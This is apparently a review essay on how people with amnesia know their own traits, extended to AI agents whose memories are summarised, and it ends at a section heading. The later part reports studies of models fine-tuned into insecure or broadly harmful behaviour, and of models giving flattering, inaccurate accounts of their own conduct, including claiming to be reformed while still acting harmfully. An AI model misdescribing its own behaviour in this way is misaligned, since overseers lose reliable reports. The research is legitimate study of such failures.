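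If the ratings are sound, K.C. could update his self-description and the other patients could not. Klein attributes the difference between K.C. and K.R. to semantic memory, which was largely intact in K.C. but badly impaired in K.R. K.R. had kept some old knowledge too, so K.C. must also have been able to learn new facts to update his self-description. Klein cites a 1991 experiment by Tulving and colleagues that reported lasting semantic learning in amnesia. The same explanation could apply to the seven patients if their amnesia prevented them from learning new facts as well as remembering new events.

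### Patients with impaired or uncertain self-ratings

In 2003, Klein and colleagues wrote that nobody had documented a person who lost knowledge of their own traits but kept the other components of the self. *Autobiographical memory unknown* (Wank, Robertson and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that comes closer to this description, a man whose strokes extensively damaged both medial temporal lobes but spared the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. He had lost his memories of events and many facts about his own life, and his ratings of both his current and his earlier personality were impaired.

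He still understood what the trait words meant and could rate another person reliably and accurately, so the problem wasn't that he misunderstood the task. He could also draw on his idea of himself in other ways. He was almost the reverse of D.B., who could describe himself but not his daughter. The two cases suggest that knowledge of one's own traits and knowledge of other people's can fail separately.

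Wank and colleagues propose that the medial temporal lobes help store and retrieve personal facts linked to particular times and places, and that people need such facts to know their own traits. For example, someone's belief that they are patient may depend partly on knowing that they spent ten years teaching young children. If so, trait summaries are less independent of a person's past than the abstraction model implies. But D.B. still rated himself accurately after losing more than half of the facts researchers asked him about. K.C.'s case also shows that severe medial temporal damage doesn't always impair trait knowledge.

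Wank (2022), in *The Dynamics and Organization of Autobiographical Memory*, discusses a second patient, who also had medial temporal damage and trouble rating her current and earlier traits, but had prefrontal damage as well. Unlike the man, she had difficulty with her general idea of herself and couldn't reliably rate someone she knew well. Wank suggests that accurate self-ratings require both a working self-concept, which depends on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and a store of facts about one's life for it to draw on.

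Amnesia can also affect how certain people are about their traits. *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues, 2023) describes S.G., who had lost memories of his past after his brain was short of oxygen. He was less certain of his traits than the comparison participants. They also remembered trait words better after judging whether the words described themselves rather than someone else, but S.G. did not. A person may therefore be able to complete a trait questionnaire but trust the answers less, which a correlation between two sets of ratings would not reveal.

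### Whether the patients use introspection instead

Juskenaite and colleagues propose that people can rate their traits without any stored knowledge about themselves, through what they call introspective computation. To decide whether they are independent, for example, someone might imagine having a problem they don't know how to solve, and answer yes if they notice that their first impulse is to try to fix it themselves. This requires only a rough sense of how they would react, not a detailed scene, so K.C. might have managed it even though his brain damage had impaired his ability to imagine personal events.

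Introspection would explain why D.B. could rate himself but not his daughter, since he could sense his own impulses but not hers. It would also explain K.C.'s accurate description of his new personality, because his impulses would have changed with it and he wouldn't have needed to update any record. It might even explain how W.J. could describe herself at college, since she was still a student there.

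The experiments with healthy people also don't rule out the possibility that people judge their traits by consulting a present impulse rather than looking up a summary. They suggest that people don't usually retrieve events when they make these judgments, but neither method would activate memories of events.

K.R.'s case is harder to explain this way, because introspection should have revealed the person she had become. Juskenaite and colleagues suggest that her symptoms may have come and gone, and been absent during the tests. They prefer the explanation that she could sense how she would act but no longer understood how other people would judge it. For example, someone may know that they often interrupt and still reject the word "rude" as a description of themselves.

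Some group studies support this explanation. People with early frontotemporal dementia have little memory loss but are usually unaware of dramatic changes in their personality, whereas people with early Alzheimer's disease have much worse memories but judge themselves far more accurately. In a 2014 study led by Haroun Jedidi, people with early Alzheimer's disease reported about as much personality change over ten years as healthy people did. Their ratings of both their present and past personality differed from their relatives' ratings, which one would not expect if they were relying on an old summary.

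These findings make it less likely that outdated summaries explain inaccurate self-ratings in Alzheimer's disease generally. They are less relevant to the seven patients with medial temporal damage, whose self-ratings did come closer to descriptions of their past. The case of the man in the 2022 study is also hard to reconcile with the introspection proposal. He understood the trait words and could judge another person, and his strokes had spared the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, part of the region that Juskenaite and colleagues think helps people introspect. If the proposal were right, he should have been able to rate at least his current traits, but those ratings were impaired too.

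K.R. also can't use introspection to learn what her daughter is like, nor can K.C. use it to learn what he was like before his accident. People must therefore store at least some knowledge of traits, even if they also consult their present impulses when they rate themselves.

Juskenaite and colleagues suggest a more direct test: studying patients shortly after their personalities have changed, before they could have learned much about the change. Accurate self-ratings would suggest that patients rely on introspection, while ratings that described their old personality would suggest that they rely on stored summaries. They knew of no study that had done this.

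### Whether unconscious memories could be responsible

A patient who can't recall an event may still have some trace of it. The neuroscientist Perrine Ruby suggested that K.C. had updated his self-knowledge from unconscious memories of what he had done. Klein replied that the reaction-time experiments were designed to detect activated memories whether or not people were aware of them. He also cited a 1994 study with Jeffrey Sherman, in which people updated their impressions of someone's personality as they took in new information, rather than by reviewing stored events. K.C. could likewise have revised his view of himself during an event and then forgotten it.

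Klein's experiments are weaker evidence about patients than about healthy people because they measured how quickly people recalled an event after judging a trait, which is impossible with someone who can't recall any events. An amnesic patient might still judge a trait by combining inaccurate traces of events, as in Curtis's single-store model. Klein argues that stored summaries explain the whole set of results more simply, but he concedes that current methods can't conclusively rule out that unconscious memories play a role when people form the summaries.

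### What so few cases can support

If K.C. could recall no events and still described himself accurately, then people can know their traits without recalling events. His case doesn't show how many amnesic patients could do the same, and surprising cases are probably more likely to be published. Klein and his colleagues also used tiny control groups, comparing W.J.'s ratings with those of two couples and D.B.'s with those of two healthy adults and their children. With so few people, a patient could have lost a moderate amount of self-knowledge and still looked normal.

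In these studies, "accurate" also means only moderate agreement with other people's ratings. Even healthy people's ratings of themselves had a correlation of about 0.6 with the ratings a partner or child gave them.

Within these limits, the cases support the claim that a stable self-description can persist after a person can no longer recall any events. They also suggest that keeping the description up to date is a separate ability. K.R. answered more consistently than W.J. or D.B., but her answers were years out of date. The answers themselves gave no sign of this, and the researchers discovered it only by asking people who had watched her change. Klein and colleagues advise families and clinicians to remember that people with Alzheimer's disease may see themselves as they used to be.

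K.C.'s case suggests that people can update a self-description without recalling the events that changed it. But a questionnaire about whether someone is patient doesn't test whether they know when they lose patience. Remembered events may matter more for knowing such exceptions than for knowing the general trait.

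## What particular events add to a general belief about oneself

People can judge a trait five to six seconds faster from a trait summary than by retrieving memories of relevant events, according to *On the Acquisition of Knowledge About Personality Traits* (Klein, Cosmides and colleagues, 2004).

People may not need to recall events to form a general belief about themselves. Klein and colleagues describe R.J., a 21-year-old autistic man who recalled events from his life about as poorly as people with amnesia, and probably always had. His two sets of self-ratings still correlated at 0.86. His self-ratings also correlated with his mother's ratings of him at 0.56, close to the 0.50 found for other young men and their mothers.

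It isn't obvious why people remember particular events when they also have a general belief about themselves. The events may show when the belief doesn't apply, serve as evidence for it, and help people feel that they are still the person they used to be.

### Recalling the exceptions

A trait summary describes average behavior, but people usually need to know how someone will behave in a particular situation. *Decisions and the Evolution of Memory* (Klein, Cosmides and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a host who is planning a relaxed dinner with some political activists and considers inviting Demi, who is usually calm. Remembering that Demi wasn't calm when they talked about abortion might change the host's mind. Remembering a calm evening with Demi would add little, because the summary already describes Demi as calm.

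The researchers therefore propose that people who retrieve a trait summary also retrieve events inconsistent with the trait, but not events consistent with it. They call this the scope hypothesis because the exceptions limit the scope of the generalization.

Klein, Cosmides and colleagues (2001), in *Priming Exceptions*, tested the idea with 18 students and 96 trait words. The trials that mattered most went as follows:

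1. A computer showed a word such as "kind". The student either judged whether it described them or thought of what it meant, then pressed a key.
2. A second later, the student had to recall an incident in which they had behaved in a kind way or, on other trials, in an unkind way. The computer timed how long this took.
3. After all the trials, the student rated how well each word described them.

Defining "kind" was the control task because it requires understanding the word but not judging anyone. Judging one's own kindness should not speed up recall of a kind act, as in Klein and Loftus's earlier studies, but the scope hypothesis predicts that it should speed up recall of an unkind one. In another experiment, 18 students did the same tasks with their mothers in mind.

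| Whose traits | Incident recalled | Time after defining the word | Time after judging the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | Same trait | 5.97 s | 6.30 s |
| Their own | Opposite trait | 6.78 s | 5.26 s |
| Mother's, very typical of her | Same trait | 5.84 s | 6.12 s |
| Mother's, very typical of her | Opposite trait | 10.08 s | 8.13 s |
| Mother's, moderately typical | Same trait | 8.52 s | 6.23 s |
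| Mother's, moderately typical | Opposite trait | 7.25 s | 8.17 s |

The students' results for themselves matched the prediction. Judging whether a trait described them made them about 1.5 seconds faster at recalling an incident of the opposite kind, but no reliably faster or slower at recalling one of the same kind. In a follow-up, students were also faster after judging themselves than after no task (5.05 seconds against 6.40), so the difference wasn't caused by the word-definition task slowing them down.

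For traits that were very typical of their mothers, the students showed the same pattern. For moderately typical traits the pattern reversed, and they became faster only at recalling incidents that fit the trait. Klein and colleagues conclude that the students had no summary for these traits, so they had to judge their mothers from remembered examples and had no generalization that needed exceptions.

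The 2002 paper relies on these same experiments, so it isn't a second confirmation. It also cites six earlier studies with similar results, but those concerned groups and people invented for the laboratory. Only the experiment with the students' own traits and its follow-up are direct evidence about the self.

That experiment has a weakness in its results for traits that the students rejected. For a student who thinks she is rarely rude, an exception would be a time when she was rude. Judging whether "rude" described them didn't help students recall such a time (7.32 seconds, against 7.00 after defining the word). It did help them recall being polite (5.36 seconds, against 6.52), which is how this student would expect herself to behave. Judging a trait word therefore seems to activate events that contradict the word, whether or not they contradict what the person believes.

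Klein and colleagues had expected this because, in their view, someone deciding how often they are rude also needs to know when they are not. But they mention that the effect could have a different use. When someone accuses you of dishonesty, you may remember occasions when you were honest, and these help you answer the accusation more than they help you see the limits of your honesty. The students recalled everything silently, so nobody could check what they had remembered.

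A more basic dispute is whether knowledge of one's traits is linked to memories of events that agree with it. Sakaki (2007), in *Semantic self-knowledge and episodic self-knowledge*, found that people recalled personal events faster after accessing knowledge of a similar trait than of an irrelevant one. The similar trait also helped more than a meaningless word or knowledge of the person's mother did. Sakaki concluded that trait knowledge and memories of events are linked, and that Klein and Loftus were wrong to treat them as independent.

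Klein's group replied in *The functional independence of trait self-knowledge* (2008) that Sakaki had misread their position, left out much of the research against her view, and used procedures they had warned give ambiguous results. Part of the disagreement is about what "independent" means. The scope hypothesis itself links summaries to some events, and the 2002 paper describes the two kinds of memory as independent for some tasks but not for others. If Sakaki is right, however, a summary can also make supporting events easier to recall, and exceptions would no longer have the special status the hypothesis gives them.

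### Revising an old impression

New information can change how you interpret an old event. If you learn that Fred is attracted to your wife, his help with your household repairs may no longer look like simple kindness. Klein, Cosmides and colleagues (2009), in *Evolution and Episodic Memory*, tested whether people can reinterpret an event in this way after forgetting it.

Forty students read a paragraph about Susan Bower, a designer with a daughter and a promising romance with a man called Ray. An hour or a month later, they rated her from -4 to +4. They then read that she had been happily married to Henry for 14 years, and rated her again. Each paragraph alone gave a good impression of her, but together they implied an affair. Another 40 students read about Tom West, who seemed selfish for suddenly quitting his job until they learned that his employer had asked him to cover up pollution.

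| Person and delay | Rating before the new information | Rating after it |
|---|---|---|
| Susan Bower, one hour | 2.65 | -1.65 |
| Susan Bower, one month | 2.05 | 2.40 |
| Tom West, one hour | -1.15 | 2.70 |
| Tom West, one month | -0.60 | 0.25 |

Students reversed their opinions after an hour but not after a month, when the small rise for Tom West was not statistically reliable. In a pretest, other students remembered about 8 of 13 facts about Susan after an hour. After a month, they remembered between one and two, and nobody remembered Ray.

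The students had kept their impressions in surprising detail. Before they received the new information, the average ratings of Susan on 14 traits by students who had waited an hour correlated at 0.94 with those by students who had waited a month. Her photograph, which all of them saw, could explain only part of this, because ratings by people who saw only the photograph correlated at about 0.4 with those of either group. So a month after reading a text of about 100 words, people still remembered their impressions of Susan even though they had forgotten the reasons for them.

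This finding is hard to reconcile with the experiment about mothers. If people can form a trait summary from a single paragraph, students should have had summaries for even the moderately typical traits of someone they had known all their lives. Klein and colleagues suggest that people may form a summary at once but consult events when the evidence behind it is thin. That would explain why students recalled examples of their mothers' moderately typical traits, but not why they recalled no exceptions if they had a summary.

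In another experiment, 72 students recalled the first paragraph after an hour. Of the 24 who had just learned about Susan's husband, 13 mentioned Ray within 30 seconds, compared with 3 and 2 in two other groups of 24 that hadn't. The news had evidently made them think back to the part of the story it changed.

The researchers also tested D.B., the amnesic man who could describe his own traits. He heard the first paragraph twice and formed a good opinion of Susan, but didn't change it when he heard about her husband 15 minutes after his last rating. Klein and colleagues take this as evidence that revising an opinion requires episodic memory, but it may show only that revision requires retaining the facts in some form. D.B. could learn a fact if he heard it often enough. After asking about his wife for several days, he knew that she was in the hospital, though not how he knew it. If he had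 learned about Susan's husband in the same way, he might have changed his mind about her without remembering the paragraph.

These findings concern fictional people whom the participants had just encountered. A belief about oneself usually rests on far more evidence than one paragraph, so reinterpreting a single event should matter less. But some discoveries affect many events at once. Suppose a man considers himself patient because he stayed calm through a year of late trains, and then learns that a medicine he took that year was a sedative. If he remembers the trains, he can stop counting his calmness as evidence of patience, but if he knows only that he is patient, he has no reason to connect the medicine with that belief.

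### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

The problem of forgotten evidence in philosophy is whether a belief is still justified when the person has forgotten the grounds for it. In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman approaches it through an invented student, Karen. She reads in an aptitude test report that she has a talent for science and music but not for history or philosophy, and she revises her opinion of her abilities. She then learns that the scores were someone else's.

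If Karen remembers that her new opinion came from the report, she should give up that opinion. But Harman thinks people rarely keep track of what their beliefs depend on. He discusses experiments in which people received false feedback about an ability and still believed some of it after learning it was false.

Harman compares two rules for giving up beliefs. The stricter rule is that people should stop believing something unless they can currently connect the belief with an adequate justification. Harman rejects this rule because people have forgotten their reasons for most of what they believe, so they would have to give up nearly all of it. He prefers the rule that people should stop believing something when they positively believe that their reasons for it were bad, and not just because they have forgotten those reasons.

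Under Harman's rule, someone who has forgotten every occasion behind "I am patient" may go on believing it. That seems sensible, but forgetting also makes the belief harder to correct. The students who had forgotten Ray followed the rule without fault, since they did not know that Susan's marriage had any bearing on their opinion of her, but they ended up with an opinion that students with better memories rejected.

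Alvin Goldman uses a different example in *Internalism Exposed* (1999). Sally once read in the science pages of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for people. She still believes it but has forgotten where she learned it and has no other evidence. Goldman thinks her belief is justified. He then imagines that she read it in an unreliable tabloid instead. Her present state of mind could be exactly the same, but he thinks this belief is unjustified, so the difference must lie in how she acquired it.

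On this view, memory preserves justification, so a belief formed on good grounds stays justified while the person remembers it, unless they later get reason to doubt it. The opposing view is that only grounds the person has now can justify a belief. Its defenders can answer that Sally does have such grounds, since she seems to remember a fact and knows that her memory is usually reliable. Goldman objects that the tabloid reader has the same grounds, so both beliefs would be justified. A defender might accept this and say that the tabloid reader is reasonable but unlucky.

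The two views differ on whether a belief such as "I am patient" is justified. Suppose Ana came to believe it over ten years of calmly teaching beginners to drive, while Ben believes it because of one flattering remark. Both have forgotten where the belief came from. If memory preserves justification, Ana's belief is justified and Ben's isn't, although neither can tell which kind of origin their own belief had. If justification depends on present grounds, the two beliefs are equally justified as long as Ana and Ben feel equally sure, hear the same things from friends and are equally calm in a queue today.

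Personality traits such as patience can change over time, unlike the health benefits of broccoli. K.R., the woman with Alzheimer's disease who described her earlier personality, may once have had excellent grounds for her self-description. Even if her memory preserved those grounds, they supported a belief about her past. A belief about what someone is like now also needs recent evidence, and an undated trait summary doesn't show whether such evidence exists.

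The preservation view fits ordinary practice better, since people rely on thousands of facts whose sources they have forgotten. But it offers no way to check whether a particular belief was well founded when it was formed. *Decisions and the Evolution of Memory* describes several ways that remembered events make this possible. One unfriendly act should change your opinion of Fred much less if 30 friendly acts support it than if three do, but you can only tell the difference if you know roughly how many there were. Remembered events also include where the information came from. If most of what you know against a colleague, Adam, came from Rhonda, and you find out that she has been stalking him since he broke up with her, you can discard her stories and keep what you saw yourself.

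Remembering particular events lets people examine their general beliefs about themselves. If a woman remembers that only her brother ever called her selfish, and always during quarrels over money, she can give the word less weight than if she remembered only that people have called her selfish. Remembered events also help people justify their beliefs to others. *Why might animals remember* describes a proposal by Mahr and colleagues that episodic memory exists partly to let people represent the reasons for their beliefs and communicate them.

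### Feeling like the same person

Memories of events may also give people the sense that they have been the same person over time. Many readers take John Locke to have argued that a person's identity extends as far back as their memory does. In *Sameness and the self*, Klein (2014) retells an objection by Thomas Reid. A general remembers winning a battle as a young officer. As an officer he remembered being flogged as a schoolboy, but he has since forgotten it. If memory determines identity, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy.

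Reid's objection concerns what makes someone the same person. It leaves open whether people need memories to feel like the same person. Tippett, Prebble and Addis (2018), in *The Persistence of the Self over Time*, asked 15 people with Alzheimer's disease, 15 with a milder memory impairment and a group of healthy people whether they were still the same person as in their early twenties, and why. Both patient groups believed in their own continuity as much as the healthy people did. One person with Alzheimer's disease answered, "I feel like I'm the same", but couldn't say why.

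The people with Alzheimer's disease gave less sophisticated explanations of how they had stayed the same person than the healthy group did. When they told their life stories, they also connected events less often to the kind of person they were. Among them, those who believed most strongly that their core self had persisted explained it least well. Memory may matter more for explaining how one has stayed the same person than for believing it.

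However, most of these patients probably still remembered some events. *Autobiographical memory in Alzheimer's disease*, a review, reports that people in the mild to moderate stages can still recall some memories they consider central to who they are. They rate these memories as contributing about as much to their sense of continuity as healthy older people rate their own. A few remaining events might be enough to support a general belief about oneself.

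Davis, Tippett and Addis (2026), in *Towards a comprehensive understanding of the processes underlying phenomenological continuity*, review 153 publications on the sense of being the same person over time. Some link poorer memory for events with a weaker sense of continuity. In others, people with amnesia after hippocampal damage were as likely as healthy people to say they were fundamentally the same person as before. The review considers several other sources for this sense, including habits, a stable course of life, and signals from inside the body such as the heartbeat. One woman felt less continuous with her earlier self because of a scar from heart surgery, and her sense of continuity returned as she came to accept the scar as part of her body. Her case suggests that a change in the body can disturb the sense of continuity without any loss of memory. But the evidence on internal signals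 is mostly theoretical, and Davis and colleagues found no study that directly tested whether people who sense these signals poorly feel less continuous.

Some people with severe amnesia seem to lose their continuity. Clive Wearing, an English musician, repeatedly reported that he was conscious for the first time. *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment'* describes three more patients who at times felt they had just awakened. Two of them found the experience strange. These patients may have lost their connection with the last few minutes more than with their distant past. D.B. and K.C. could recall no events at all, but the studies of them describe no such awakenings.

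Klein argues that people can keep their sense of persisting through time even when they lose memories of particular events. He and his colleagues had found that semantic knowledge of one's own traits was stable in every group of patients they had tested, and in D.B. He suggests that this knowledge may be the basis of that sense.

When Klein asked D.B. whether he felt like the same person as before his heart attack, D.B. said "well not really", because he couldn't remember as he used to. But he had no doubt that he had lived a long life, and he hoped to "keep at it". Klein distinguishes evidence of being the same person from the feeling of it, which D.B. still had even though he couldn't supply the evidence.

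Because D.B. kept both the feeling and his trait knowledge, his case can't show that one depends on the other. Klein ultimately attributes the feeling instead to a basic awareness of being the one who has the experiences. His most striking example is Zasetsky, a Russian soldier with a severe brain injury who had lost most of his personal memories and said he had no clear idea of his preferences, beliefs, values or goals. Yet he was distressed by what had happened to him and worked for years to recover some of what he had lost.

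This counts against the idea that people need self-knowledge to feel continuous, but the evidence is indirect. Klein infers Zasetsky's feeling of continuity from his distress and hope, which make sense only if he thought of his earlier and later life as his own. Nobody measured whether Zasetsky could still judge his own traits. A better test would be to question patients whose trait knowledge is measurably impaired, such as the man whose strokes left him unable to rate his past or present personality accurately. If they still felt like the same person, their trait summaries could not be sustaining that feeling.

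## What agents can know about themselves from generalized memories

People who can't recall anything they have done still have their habits and inclinations, and may learn something about themselves by noticing how they react. An AI agent whose history has been reduced to a summary can also draw on the tendencies its model acquired in training and, usually, on its standing instructions.

### Three sources of self-knowledge

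An agent can learn about itself from its model's trained weights, from written instructions or a profile, and from the record of its work.

| Source | Example | What it can support | Effect of compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | A tendency to take risks | Traits and abilities of the model | None |
| Instructions or profile | "You are Paul, a personal assistant" | The agent's role and standing commitments | None if the scaffold sends them every time, but a summary may drop them if they exist only in the conversation |
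| Record of past work | Three of five database migrations failed | The agent's history, and traits, abilities and commitments particular to it | A summary replaces it |

All agents running on the same model share its weights. The weights may give an agent a tendency to test its code, but they don't record whether it did so last Tuesday. A profile can change an agent as well as describe it, because an agent that reads before every task that it is cautious may act more cautiously. For this reason, *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) compares an agent's self-description to a constitution.

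Only the record covers what a particular agent has done. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* describes a coding agent that had just repaired a fault when the program managing its context dropped the record of the edit but kept an earlier analysis of the faulty code. The agent reread the file, found code it had no record of writing, and concluded that the issue had "already been fixed". This was correct, but the agent didn't know that it had made the repair itself.

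### Describing a tendency learned from examples

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues tested whether models can describe their own tendencies without being told about them. They fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on a small set of examples. Some of the examples showed risky or cautious choices, but none contained a statement such as "I take risks", as Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues explain in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). The models later described their new tendency with significant accuracy, in conversations that contained none of the examples.

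Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted the answers that matched the training. All the answers about risky choices matched, as did 82 to 85 percent of those about insecure code and 56 to 72 percent of those about a game in which the model had to get someone to say a secret word.

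When the researchers applied the internal change behind one tendency to questions about another, only 10 to 22 percent of answers counted as self-aware, so the models had not simply learned to admit to bad behavior.

Plunkett and colleagues allow two explanations of Betley and colleagues' result. The models may have had some access to their own tendencies, or the training that made them take risks may also have made them describe themselves as risk-takers. Either would produce a true description. But if the description is only a side effect of the training, later training could change the behavior without changing the description, or the reverse.

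In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested models across such a reversal. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which made the models broadly harmful, and then on correct answers. On scales from 0 to 1, average harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43 after the second training, and the models' ratings of their own harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the first used only the worst of ten responses to each prompt. Still, the two smaller models rated themselves as largely reformed while their behavior stayed considerably more harmful than before the first training. They overstated a partial improvement, whereas K.R., the woman with Alzheimer's disease, described a personality she no longer had.

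In a more detailed test, Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 characters, each with random preferences about one kind of purchase, such as how much ceiling height matters in an apartment. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini learned the preferences from 50 choices per character. The models then reported how much importance they gave each feature, and these reports correlated with the importance it had in their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which hadn't seen the choices, the correlations were 0.10 and -0.01, so common sense about purchases doesn't explain the result. Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which only a model with 32 billion parameters showed signs of reporting random preferences accurately.

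### Tendencies that models fail to describe

Models are much worse at describing their ordinary behavior than a tendency researchers have just instilled in them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how nine models behaved on nine sets of tests and asked them to predict the results. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each academic subject when met with disagreement.

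| What the model answered | Average correlation with its behavior |
|---|---|
| How it would behave, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| How it would behave, with the exact test questions in view | 0.24 |
| How capable AI agents in general would behave, with the same questions | 0.28 |

Other models' predictions about themselves correlated better still, at 0.35. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models were mostly describing AI assistants in general. Their self-descriptions were also flattering, since they predicted less harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents generally. Newer and larger models weren't detectably better at predicting their own behavior.

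The conflict with the earlier experiments may arise partly because the researchers measured different things. Betley and colleagues asked whether a model has a tendency, while Blandfort and Pawar mainly scored whether it knows when the tendency is stronger or weaker. A model might know that it gives in to pressure without knowing that it does so more often about law than about physics. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some models said they would never give in but sometimes did.

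Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, found a similar gap after fine-tuning a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to leave five common ingredients, such as garlic and butter, out of its recipes. The model could apply this rule to one dish at a time but could rarely state it. Training raised the share of dishes for which it avoided all five ingredients from 4 to about 90 percent. When asked which traditional ingredients it would avoid, the original model named 0.48 of the five on average, and the trained versions named 0.16 or 0.07, depending on the training method. Yet when asked which ingredients it would use in a particular dish, a trained model predicted its own recipes with 87.8 percent accuracy. Guessing from how often it avoided each ingredient would have given 77.4 percent.

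### How far the comparison with amnesia goes

K.C. and D.B. described their own traits without recalling any event, and fine-tuned models describe their tendencies without access to the training examples. In both cases, researchers are unsure how they do it. Juskenaite and colleagues suggested that amnesic patients might consult a present impulse instead of a stored summary, and Agarwal's model did best when a question let it work out what it would do. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the reports Plunkett and colleagues collected may reflect stored self-knowledge instead of monitoring of the model's current state. They tested two other kinds of experiment that seemed to show such monitoring and found simpler explanations sufficient.

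The comparison fails in several ways. K.C. had lived through the events he could not recall, but most of the examples of risky choices were not things the model had done, so its self-description isn't left over from experiences it has forgotten.

D.B.'s description also fitted him much better than it fitted the other parents in the study. In Blandfort and Pawar's comparable check, a model's predictions correlated at 0.27 with its own behavior and at 0.25 with other models' behavior.

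K.C.'s self-description changed after his accident, whereas ten failed migrations don't change an agent's weights. Training the model on a record of its behavior can update its self-description, but Blandfort and Pawar found that this training also changes the behavior. The new description may therefore partly fit the model as it was before the training.

An agent can, however, read a complete record of its past, which K.C. could not do from memory. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models their own results from other parts of a test, the models' predictions correlated with their behavior at 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same results as an outside analyst, reached 0.28. The record helped the models predict their own behavior, but they had no advantage over the outside analyst in using it.

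### Agents that revise their own profiles

In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied what agents write about themselves when they can revise their profiles. They placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where an agent without water dies. Each agent started with a profile containing its values, goals, personality and moral boundaries, such as "I will not kill a child". The characters ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless.

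1. During the simulation, an agent could write down memories, which received importance scores from 1 to 10.
2. When the scores of its new memories added up to a set threshold, the agent entered a reflection step.
3. It then saw its original profile, its current one and selected memories of high importance, and decided whether to revise the current profile. The original stayed fixed.

Across nine runs of up to 300 steps, the agents added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles. The largest group, 27, concerned self-deception, including one agent's "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy". Hale, a water trader, revised his profile five times in one run without completing a trade, and finally described himself as "capable of self-deception".

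Ng and colleagues warn against reading these statements as hard-won self-knowledge. In the prompt, they showed each agent an old and a new version of itself and asked whether it had changed, which encourages a story of moral growth. The model's training may also favor such language. The simulation recorded every action, but the researchers didn't test whether the revisions matched the agents' past actions or changed their later ones.

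The memories behind a revision were also a selected sample. An agent that walked peacefully past others 50 times and attacked once would probably give the attack a high score and leave out most of the walks. Its profile could then describe it as violent, with some justification, and still be wrong about what it usually does. Survival narrowed the sample further, because Hale died before reflecting in six of his nine runs.

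In a separate test, Ng and colleagues varied the threshold. Within 40 steps, five of the 25 agents revised their profiles at a threshold of 40, two at 80, and one at 150. How often an agent updates its self-description can therefore depend on a setting unrelated to how much the agent has changed.

### Restoring a profile while the memories remain

Tallam tested the opposite case, in which someone restores the agent's original profile but leaves its memories unchanged. An agent running on GPT-4.1 mini started with a profile that described it as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a profile that described it as concise and decisive, and the agent then stored memories of dealing with users who wanted speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original profile and gave the agent five risky tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment. GPT-4.1 scored the responses.

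| Self-description | Memories | Decisive style | Match with the current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Accumulated | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Accumulated | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the score for decisive style by 5.0 points, and 3.4 of those points remained after the original description was restored, a ratio Tallam reports as 0.68. An agent that relied on its restored profile would have described itself as careful while still acting decisively.

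It may have had a good reason to do so, because its memories recorded users who preferred quick, confident answers. The test was also small, and a single model judged the results.

A follow-up with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 used ten tasks and replaced the judge with measurements of how far each response was from the original agent's. Measured by meaning, the restored agents' responses were on average 78 and 80 percent as far from the original agent's as those of agents with both the edited description and the memories. But this time the memories were 50 general questions and answers about software, which gave the agents no reason to be decisive. Agents with the edited description and no memories gave responses about as far from the original agent's as the restored agents did. Tallam concedes that adding almost any text to the context might have changed the responses this much, and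 plans to compare the memories with neutral text of the same length. The experiments so far show that restoring a profile doesn't guarantee the old behavior, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from what the memories contain.

### A persona that stays in the conversation

Another agent stopped acting in its role even though the conversation still contained a full description of that role. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates an assistant called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and performed automatic checks between conversations. In February 2026, after a series of these checks, its user greeted it on the chat service Discord. The agent referred to Paul as someone else and denied that it could send messages on Discord, even though it was using Discord at the time.

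Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repeated checks had worn the persona away, but replaying the same conversation with the persona in the system instructions caused no failure. The cause was the scaffold, which included the persona in the system instructions when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed. The conversation remained intact, including all the evidence that the agent was Paul.

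In the main experiment, the agent went through between one and 15 automatic checks before a person wrote to it. It failed in 37 of 40 sessions when the persona was missing from the system instructions, and in none of 20 when the scaffold sent the persona every time. The failures included treating Paul as someone else, not recognizing the chat channel, and answering a person with a code meant for the automatic checks. Without the persona, the agent failed in all ten sessions that had only one check. But when the last exchange before the persona disappeared was a rich conversation with a person, the agent never treated Paul as someone else in 20 sessions. Recent conversation can therefore keep an agent in its role for a while without the instructions.

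Some agents seemed to recover when the person objected. But when Fraile Navarro asked 18 of these agents who was speaking, only one answered as Paul. All 17 agents that had the persona in their instructions throughout answered as Paul. Fraile Navarro revised the method for classifying these answers after the raters disagreed, but the original method gave a similar contrast, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

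An agent that answers "I'm Claude" is right about its model but has lost track of its assigned role. In the original incident, it also had a false belief about what it could do. Compaction didn't cause these failures, because the whole history was still there. But they suggest a risk for agents whose role exists only in the conversation, since a summary may not keep an agent in its role if the complete history could not.

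### An invented example: 40 deployments

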